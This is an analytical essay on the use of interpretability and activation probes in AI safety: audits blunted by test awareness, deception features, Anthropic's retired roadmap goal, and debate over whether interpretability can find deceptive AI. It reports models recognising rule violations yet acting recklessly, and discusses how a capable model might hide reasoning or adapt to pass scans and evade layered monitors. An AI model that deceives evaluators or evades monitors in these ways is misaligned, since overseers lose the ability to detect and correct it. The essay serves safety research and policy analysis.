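An observed rate of 1% would then mean a true rate of about 1.4%, which is worse but not alarmingly so. But if the method detected only half of the model's suspicions, the real share would be 58% and the true rate 2.4%. When a model suspects a test nearly every time, as Sonnet 4.5 may have done, the audit shows almost nothing about how it behaves when it has no suspicion. (The calculation assumes that the transcripts are otherwise alike, which is doubtful, because the most tempting scenarios may also be the least realistic.)

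To study particular incidents, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same outside summary, lists features labelled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers estimated each feature's importance by calculating how a small change in it would affect the model's output. This is a reasonable use for sparse autoencoders, since someone investigating a strange incident doesn't know in advance which concept to look for.

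Feature labels need careful reading, because a feature labelled "guilt", like the deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet, may also respond to fiction. If the feature is active during a reckless action, that is evidence that the model represented the action as wrong, not that it felt ashamed. This evidence is still useful, because a model that breaks a rule by mistake needs a different remedy from one that recognises the violation and goes ahead. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses suggest the models recognised the violation when they acted recklessly.

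Developers can detect some signs of test awareness without access to a model's internals. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5, also released in June, wrote that it might be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did. The case for interpretability is strongest for test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output.

How much this evidence affects decisions is less clear. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview largely because of the model's cyber skills, and didn't cite the interpretability findings as the reason. The Opus 4.7 result didn't prevent a release. This evidence may have led Anthropic to change a model's training or trust a test less, but a long section on it in a system card doesn't prove that it did.

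### The roadmap goal that Anthropic retired

Until October 2026, Anthropic had a public goal to use interpretability before release. The May 2026 version of its roadmap set a target date of 1 October for a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution". The Constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, and the company promised to keep the public version up to date and systematically check its training data against it. It also promised to use findings from interpretability research in its alignment assessments, test its methods on intentionally misaligned models, and publish the results in system cards or Risk Reports. This was far more modest than Amodei's goal of using interpretability to detect most model problems by 2027.

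On 19 October, Anthropic reported on each part of the goal. It had kept the Constitution public and up to date. Interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and interpretability evidence featured "in all recent system cards". Anthropic had also tested its alignment arguments with intentionally misaligned models, though less extensively than planned. The check on training data had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching, so Anthropic no longer runs it routinely. A recent repeat on a sample again found nothing.

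Anthropic then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. It promised to publish more about its thinking and to keep updating the Constitution.

Anthropic reported success on the interpretability part, and the disappointing results were elsewhere, so the retirement is not a sign that Anthropic has lost faith in the method. Interpretability also appears in the recent system cards for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

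But outsiders have lost a way to hold Anthropic to it. None of the five dated goals left in the public summary mentions interpretability. One is to have comprehensive records of the company's internal AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for dangerous behaviour by people or models. Another is to automatically investigate attacks across many users. Anthropic could use activations for either goal, but it could meet both as written by reading only text and logs.

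Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from July 2026, still lists alignment assessments "meaningfully incorporating mechanistic interpretability" among the company's plans for AI that can automate large research teams. According to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere and adds no new ones. The roadmap is one of its sources, so the July wording may partly rest on a goal that Anthropic has since retired. Under the policy, roadmap goals are public targets rather than hard commitments.

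Anthropic removes some details from the public roadmap to protect its intellectual property and to avoid helping attackers. The full version is available to all full-time employees, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. The unpublished text may contain more about safeguards that use model internals. Anthropic also redacts its Risk Reports, but aims to have outside experts review them. A reviewer with enough access could confirm that a probe is running, and how often it is wrong, without revealing how it works.

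### The developers compared

| Developer | Use before release | Monitoring in service | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probes, features and steering in alignment assessments | Cyber probes announced with Opus 4.6 and used on Mythos Preview. Weapons monitor ran in shadow on Sonnet 4.5; later live use likely but undated. Unclear whether Fable 5's classifiers read activations. | Anthropic, October 2026; Fortune, February 2026; *Section 3*, on the card of April 2026; Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 |
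| Google DeepMind | Researchers read transcripts from Gemini 3's training; use of activations unclear | Cyber probes in user-facing Gemini | Nanda, 2025; Kramár and colleagues, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire researchers to watch training runs, with access to internal signals | Topic filter followed by a larger classifier; use of activations unclear | IT之家, 2026; Cunningham and colleagues, January 2026 |

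Meta, xAI, Mistral and the leading Chinese developers aren't in the table, but that isn't evidence that they have no probes or have said nothing about them. Whether most developers of the most capable models have disclosed cyber probes in service depends on which companies are counted. If only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are counted, two of the three have. If Meta and xAI are included, at least one more company would have to disclose them to make a majority. If Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba are included too, three more would have to, instead of one.

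## Forecasts and the reasons behind them

Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast of when internal-state controls will be standard practice. The best-known predictions about interpretability concern something much harder, a dependable examination that would find most of what is wrong with a model. They tell us little about the probes that Google and Anthropic already run, so it helps to keep three possible developments apart:

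- Most frontier developers use probes to catch known kinds of misuse. Google and Anthropic have disclosed such probes for cyberattacks.
- Most frontier developers include evidence from a model's internals in their pre-release assessments. Anthropic does so regularly, while Google and OpenAI have disclosed much less.
- Developers can reliably detect most problems in a model, including problems nobody thought to look for. No developer appears to claim this ability.

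These events could happen many years apart. Developers can use a probe to detect cyberattacks without understanding how the model works, and they can put interpretability findings in a system card even if the method misses half of the model's faults.

### Amodei's bet and Anthropic's goal

Amodei's essay came out on 24 April 2025, and Gülen (2025) reported on it the next day in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*. The essay contains a prediction and a target, with different dates.

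Amodei wrote that, on the field's current trajectory, he would "bet strongly in favor" of researchers developing what he calls an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. This would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. It would be very likely to reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit, and many other problems. Developers would use it as doctors use scans, examining a model, treating it with more training and then examining it again.

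He gave no probability, and it is unclear whether his strong bet was on success within five years or within ten. If "strongly" means 80% and the chance of success is the same every year, then 80% within ten years implies about 55% (1 − √0.2) within five, and 80% within five years implies 96% within ten. Anyone scoring the prediction in 2030 would need to know which he meant.

Anthropic's target is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A company sets a target to direct its own work, and may choose one it has only a modest chance of meeting. Even the end of 2027 is more than two years before the earliest date in Amodei's prediction. The two dates are compatible if detecting most problems is easier than building the full MRI, or if Anthropic made its target deliberately ambitious.

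It would be difficult to establish that Anthropic had met the goal, because "most" requires an estimate of how many problems a model has, including those nobody has found. Ecologists face the same difficulty when they count fish in a lake, and one of their methods could help. Suppose black-box tests find 30 problems in a model, and an interpretability team that hasn't seen those results finds 20, of which 15 are on both lists. The interpretability team has found half of the problems on the other list. If that is typical, it has found half of all the problems, and the total is

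30 × 20 / 15 = 40

This assumes that the two methods find problems independently. But a glaring fault is probably easy to find with either, so the true total would be higher than estimated and the team's share lower.

Another approach is to plant faults and count how many the investigators find. Amodei describes an exercise in which a red team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams worked out what was wrong, some with the help of interpretability tools. Such exercises give a detection rate for faults that people think to plant, which may be easier to find than faults that arise by themselves.

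Anthropic does not appear to have reported whether it is on course to meet its 2027 goal. Its October 2026 roadmap update doesn't mention the goal, and the alignment goal it retired in that update was a different, easier one. Meanwhile, the interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. Anthropic says on its web page that the team increasingly applies its methods to real models and can describe some of their inner workings in plain language. This is relevant progress, but it doesn't provide a detection rate.

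Amodei was in a hurry because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he was very concerned about deploying them without better interpretability. Anthropic's roadmap now says that its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. If that happens, those systems will arrive about three years before the earliest date in Amodei's prediction. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and that they could use some of it to work on interpretability. Even if they used a full two-year lead to wait, they would still be about a year short of that date.

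### Nanda's argument about deceptive AI

Neel Nanda, writing in a personal capacity, had published a reply to Amodei's essay by 5 May 2025, less than two weeks after it appeared. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) argued that current lines of research will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

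Nanda had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to reach such reliability. The case for this is simple. A deceptive model can say whatever its examiners want to hear, but faking its internal computation seems much harder. Nanda's objection is that people who make this case notice every weakness of black-box methods and overlook equally serious ones in interpretability. (He later edited his post to acknowledge that Amodei had not claimed that interpretability was the only way.)

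One weakness is that researchers miss things. Amodei wrote in his essay that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would make the known share about 3%. Nanda also thinks models have a long tail of messy rules and special cases beside their cleaner mechanisms. He guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in the cleaner part, but he can't be sure.

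Researchers also lack known correct answers against which to check their explanations. Nanda gave an example in a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. A well-known study edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. It looked as if the researchers had replaced a fact. But if a user mentioned loving the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could also answer Rome. The edit had apparently added a signal for Rome strong enough to override other facts, and the model may still have stored the fact that the tower is in Paris. Both explanations fitted the original results, so researchers had to think of another test to tell them apart.

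Proving that something is absent is harder still. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive, and a test catches 80% of deceptive models without ever accusing an honest one. If the test finds nothing, the remaining chance of deception is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

where p is the original chance and m is the share of deceptive models that the test misses. With p = 0.1 and m = 0.2, this comes to about 2.2%. To get it down to 0.1%, the test would have to miss fewer than 1% of deceptive models. Worse, nobody knows m for models that became deceptive by themselves, because researchers can measure it only on models they have made deceptive on purpose.

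Nanda adds that a capable model might learn to arrange its internal computations so that the available tools can't read them. This is also a problem for Amodei's comparison with medicine because a model, unlike a tumour, could adapt to the scanner. If developers repeatedly train a model until its scan looks clean, it could learn to pass the scan while the fault remains.

He is less confident about this than his title suggests. He says he is forecasting research progress, which is hard to do, and he doesn't feel able to predict what would happen if thousands of AI researchers worked on interpretability at once.

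### One layer among several

Nanda wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Interpretability could help even if it were no more accurate than other methods, as long as it made different mistakes. He told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". He also said he had come to see the field as having a high chance of moderate impact, rather than a low chance of enormous impact.

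The benefit of using several layers depends on how a developer connects them. Suppose a probe and a text monitor each catch 80% of bad behaviour and err independently. If both check everything and either can raise the alarm, they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and five such layers would catch more than 99.9%. But if the text monitor checks only what the probe flags, and both must agree, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, which is worse than either alone, although it saves money and reduces false alarms. Nanda recommends probes as a cheap first layer that calls in more expensive tests, an arrangement of this second kind, which lowers the detection rate unless the probe's threshold is low.

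The assumption that detectors make independent errors is also more plausible for some threats than for others. Two detectors may well make unrelated mistakes on a clumsy request for malware. But a model trying to avoid detection would try to get past all the layers at once, so multiplying their miss rates would greatly underestimate the chance that they all miss it.

### Replies to Nanda

The LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* contains more agreement than dissent. One commenter with a background in neuroscience wrote that the same problems hold back brain research. The commenter thinks easier experiments would not have removed the basic difficulties, whereas many interpretability researchers seem to assume that neuroscientists would have figured out how the brain works if they could record every neuron and repeat every experiment.

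One objection is that deception could hide in the part of a model that nobody understands. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could perhaps build a new model from the explained part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. One commenter agreed in principle but said this was far off, since no published explanation they knew of accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model it was meant to explain. Another disagreed that this would work, at least with what researchers currently call understanding. The exact strength of each feature in an explanation also matters, so the explanation can carry more information than the features' labels suggest. A stricter definition of understanding might remove that problem, but many rules that make sense individually could still combine into something nobody expected.

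Someone else argued that developers may not need high reliability, because a nearly aligned and highly capable model will either help its developers make its successor safer or deceive them to preserve its own goals. Developers would then only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one model to the next, which they could measure with a fairly crude instrument. If so, Nanda's medium reliability would be very useful. But the argument assumes that models fall clearly into those two groups and that the instrument's error rate stays the same as models change. If each new model hides its deception slightly better, measured deception could fall while actual deception rises.

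A third exchange compared safeguards to a handicap in chess. A weak player can beat a superhuman program that starts without its queen, so perhaps enough safeguards would give people a similar advantage over a superintelligent system. The reply was that a chess program can't change the rules or rearrange the board, whereas a system acting in the real world might. Commenters also pointed to a program trained to play without its queen, which beats many strong human players. The example shows that a large enough advantage can let the weaker player win, but it gives no way to tell how large the advantage has to be.

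Nanda seems to have the stronger argument about certifying very advanced systems. His argument is much weaker against probes that detect misuse, because a user who asks for malware can't rearrange the model's internals, and the developer knows what to look for. Nanda also says probes take very little compute and are surprisingly effective. Someone could accept everything he says about deception and still expect most developers to be running misuse probes within a couple of years.

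### Surveys, markets and scenarios

General forecasts of AI progress concern what models will be able to do, and predictions about safeguards are much rarer. The FAS memo says that "AI companies project" it will take 5 to 10 years to understand model internals reliably, while experts expect systems with human-level abilities as early as 2027. Its only source for the companies' projection is Amodei's essay, so it attributes one chief executive's bet to the industry, and counting the memo as a separate forecast would count Amodei's twice. The 2027 date comes from a scenario report about AI capabilities, and the memo doesn't use it to predict when any safeguard will be adopted.

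Prediction markets don't fill the gap either. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, explained the DeepMind team's change of direction in December 2025. LessWrong attached a market to the post, but that market only gave the probability (45%) that the post would rank among the site's top fifty of the year.

The excitement over Cammarata's essay in October 2026 produced predictions without dates. *The Beauty of Something Grown* reports that Cammarata thinks interpretability might be far more tractable than people assumed, "possibly in the near term". thezvi considers the work an important update but doesn't think it shows that interpretability will soon be solved. Neither prediction could be clearly proved wrong by a given year, and neither is about probes in products.

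A useful forecasting question needs named companies, a definition of live use and a standard of proof. One example is "Will at least four of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and xAI have stated publicly, by the end of 2028, that they use activations to monitor a model available to customers?" This question would still measure disclosure as well as adoption, because a company that used probes secretly would count as a "no".

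### Reasons to expect faster adoption

The low cost of running a probe, the reason people mention most, can't alone explain the timing. Linear probes were already cheap in 2016, but Google didn't report using them in Gemini until nearly ten years later. Developers now have models dangerous enough to need monitoring on all traffic, a change that makes a full-size text classifier expensive and a cascade attractive.

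Developers may also be losing some of their ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two companies compete, each reported this about its own flagship model, and neither benefits from publicizing the problem.

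In 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that monitoring a model's written reasoning was extraordinarily convenient but fragile. He already knew that written reasoning could be misleading. When researchers asked a model to compare two chemical elements and then reversed their order, it sometimes gave contradictory answers and justified each one without mentioning that the order had influenced it. Nanda thought this test was too strict, because the important question is whether a model could carry out a difficult plan, such as sabotaging code, without writing any of it down. That becomes more likely as models get better at reasoning silently. One of the LessWrong commenters, who works on controlling untrusted AI, had expected this kind of monitoring to fail for the models that most need it.

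This is a good reason to develop monitors for a model's own misbehaviour, but it has little to do with users who ask for help with weapons, because their requests are in plain text even when the model's reasoning is not. Probes are therefore most needed for detecting the model's own misbehaviour, where the evidence for them is weakest. In Gao's tests, adding activations to a text monitor gave no clear gain in predicting what agents would do.

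Developers could also respond by keeping written reasoning readable. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026), Anthropic now assesses the safety and monitorability of major algorithmic advances before using them in training. If it rejects advances that make reasoning harder to read, it will have less need for probes. The company has also postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 extra employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Some of them may work on probes, but Mathur doesn't say how many, and monitoring can equally mean reading text.

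AI systems might speed up the research itself. They can already write training examples for probes and describe neurons, and the FAS memo suggests that companies use their most advanced systems for interpretability research. But faster research wouldn't shorten trials on real traffic, such as a month of shadow deployment. Suppose research and engineering take 60% of the time from an idea to a working safeguard, and trials take the other 40%. Making research and engineering ten times faster would reduce the total to 0.06 + 0.40 = 46% of the original, so the whole process would be only about twice as fast. Automation also helps attackers. Anthropic found that its automated red-teaming system matched or beat its best human attackers, so safeguards that people can build faster may also need replacing sooner.

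Competition gives developers another reason to invest in interpretability. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations, and told rivals who disliked the idea to invest more themselves. One of his examples is mortgage lending, where the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. A probe wouldn't satisfy such a law because it gives a score without reasons. This kind of demand should help research into how models work more than it helps internal-state control.

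### Reasons to expect slower adoption

Maintaining probes is mainly an obstacle for companies with many fine-tuned models. Most businesses that use AI can't install a probe because they have no access to activations, but this could speed up adoption. If a developer adds a probe to a model that serves 10,000 businesses, the probe covers all of them without their doing anything.

Models with public weights are the exception. Anyone who runs such a model can read its activations but can also leave out the probe, and someone who wants help with an attack has good reason to leave it out. A company like Alibaba could monitor the copies of its models that it runs for customers, but not the ones people download. Probes would therefore miss much of the world's AI use even if every frontier developer adopted them.

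The shortage of published results from live use matters less to large developers than to regulators and outside auditors. A developer can run a probe on its own traffic for a month before adopting it and measure how many false alarms it raises, which is more informative than another company's figures would be. Regulators and auditors can't run this test, and they can hardly set a minimum standard for probes while developers keep the error rates secret.

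The difficulty of confirming alarms is also likely to hold back monitors for deception much longer than monitors for misuse. If a probe flags a request for malware, a reviewer can read the request and see whether the probe was right. One LessWrong commenter imagined a probe that finds bioengineering concepts active while a model writes a cake recipe. That might be a sign of hidden intentions, or the concepts might relate to yeast, and the reviewer can't tell which from the recipe. The commenter who works on AI control doubted that such evidence would convince anyone that a model was deceptive unless the model had also behaved badly. A developer will be reluctant to shut down a profitable model because of a score that nobody can confirm.

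### What laws and agreements ask for

A law could make internal-state controls standard regardless of their merits, but no major rule appears to require them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI lets signatories choose their own safeguards. One example it gives is monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, which a text classifier can do. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to explain how they manage severe risks but don't prescribe a technique. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 covers internal controls and outside auditors, but "internal controls" there seems to mean company procedures, not safeguards that use a model's activations.

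Amodei argued in 2025 against making companies carry out "AI MRIs", at least at that stage, because the practice was so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He instead favored requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Disclosure would let companies learn from one another and show who was behaving more responsibly. It would also help show which developers use evidence from model internals, although a rule limited to pre-release testing wouldn't cover probes used on deployed models.

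By 30 November 2026 Amodei was asking for much more. Mathur reports that the proposals would make companies assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and regulators could block a model whose risks they considered unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The article doesn't mention interpretability among the requirements, so a company might be able to comply using black-box tests alone.

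Yet a law could encourage the use of activations without naming them. If it required developers to show that they could catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't write down, they would find it hard to comply without looking inside the model. A limit on harmful answers would have a weaker effect, because developers could meet it with text classifiers and use probes only if they saved money. The FAS memo's proposal that government purchasing favour interpretable AI is more direct. This would require ranking systems by interpretability, so the memo suggests developing standard measures through the US standards institute, NIST, but acknowledges that it may be too early to do so.

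### From the first linear probe to a product

The linear probe is the only method for reading activations that has gone from a research paper to acknowledged live use. Alain and Bengio introduced it for image models in 2016, and Kramár and colleagues reported misuse probes in Gemini in January 2026, between nine and ten years later. If activation capping, also published in January 2026, took as long, it would reach products around 2035, but that estimate rests on a single case.

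The answer changes completely with the starting point:

| Starting point | Year | Time until January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes for image models | 2016 | 9 to 10 years |
| Anthropic begins applying interpretability to language models | 2021 | 4 to 5 years |
| Anthropic compares misuse probes with text classifiers | 2025 | About a year or less |

For most of the first interval, no one had a reason to put a misuse probe into a chatbot, because no widely used chatbot could help with a serious attack. A method invented today for a problem that developers already have could reach a product much sooner. Google reported its probes in January 2026, but they may have been running for some time before that.

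Even if the starting point were clear, one case would show very little about how long such methods usually take to get from paper to product. Suppose the wait has the same chance of ending in any given year. A single observed wait of 9.5 years would then give a 95% confidence interval for the average wait of about 2.6 to 375 years. This case also comes from the methods that succeeded. Sparse autoencoders and most kinds of steering have not yet reached products, and leaving them out makes the typical wait look shorter than it is.

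The ten-year interval is also a poor guide to when probes will become standard practice, because it ends when one company first uses a probe, and standard practice requires more than half of the frontier developers to do so. Inventing the probe took research, but its spread depends on whether other developers see a saving, fear they will no longer be able to see their models' reasoning, or have to satisfy a regulator. Anthropic's cyber probes became public in February 2026, about a month after Google's report, but that one-month gap is also a poor guide to when the others will follow.
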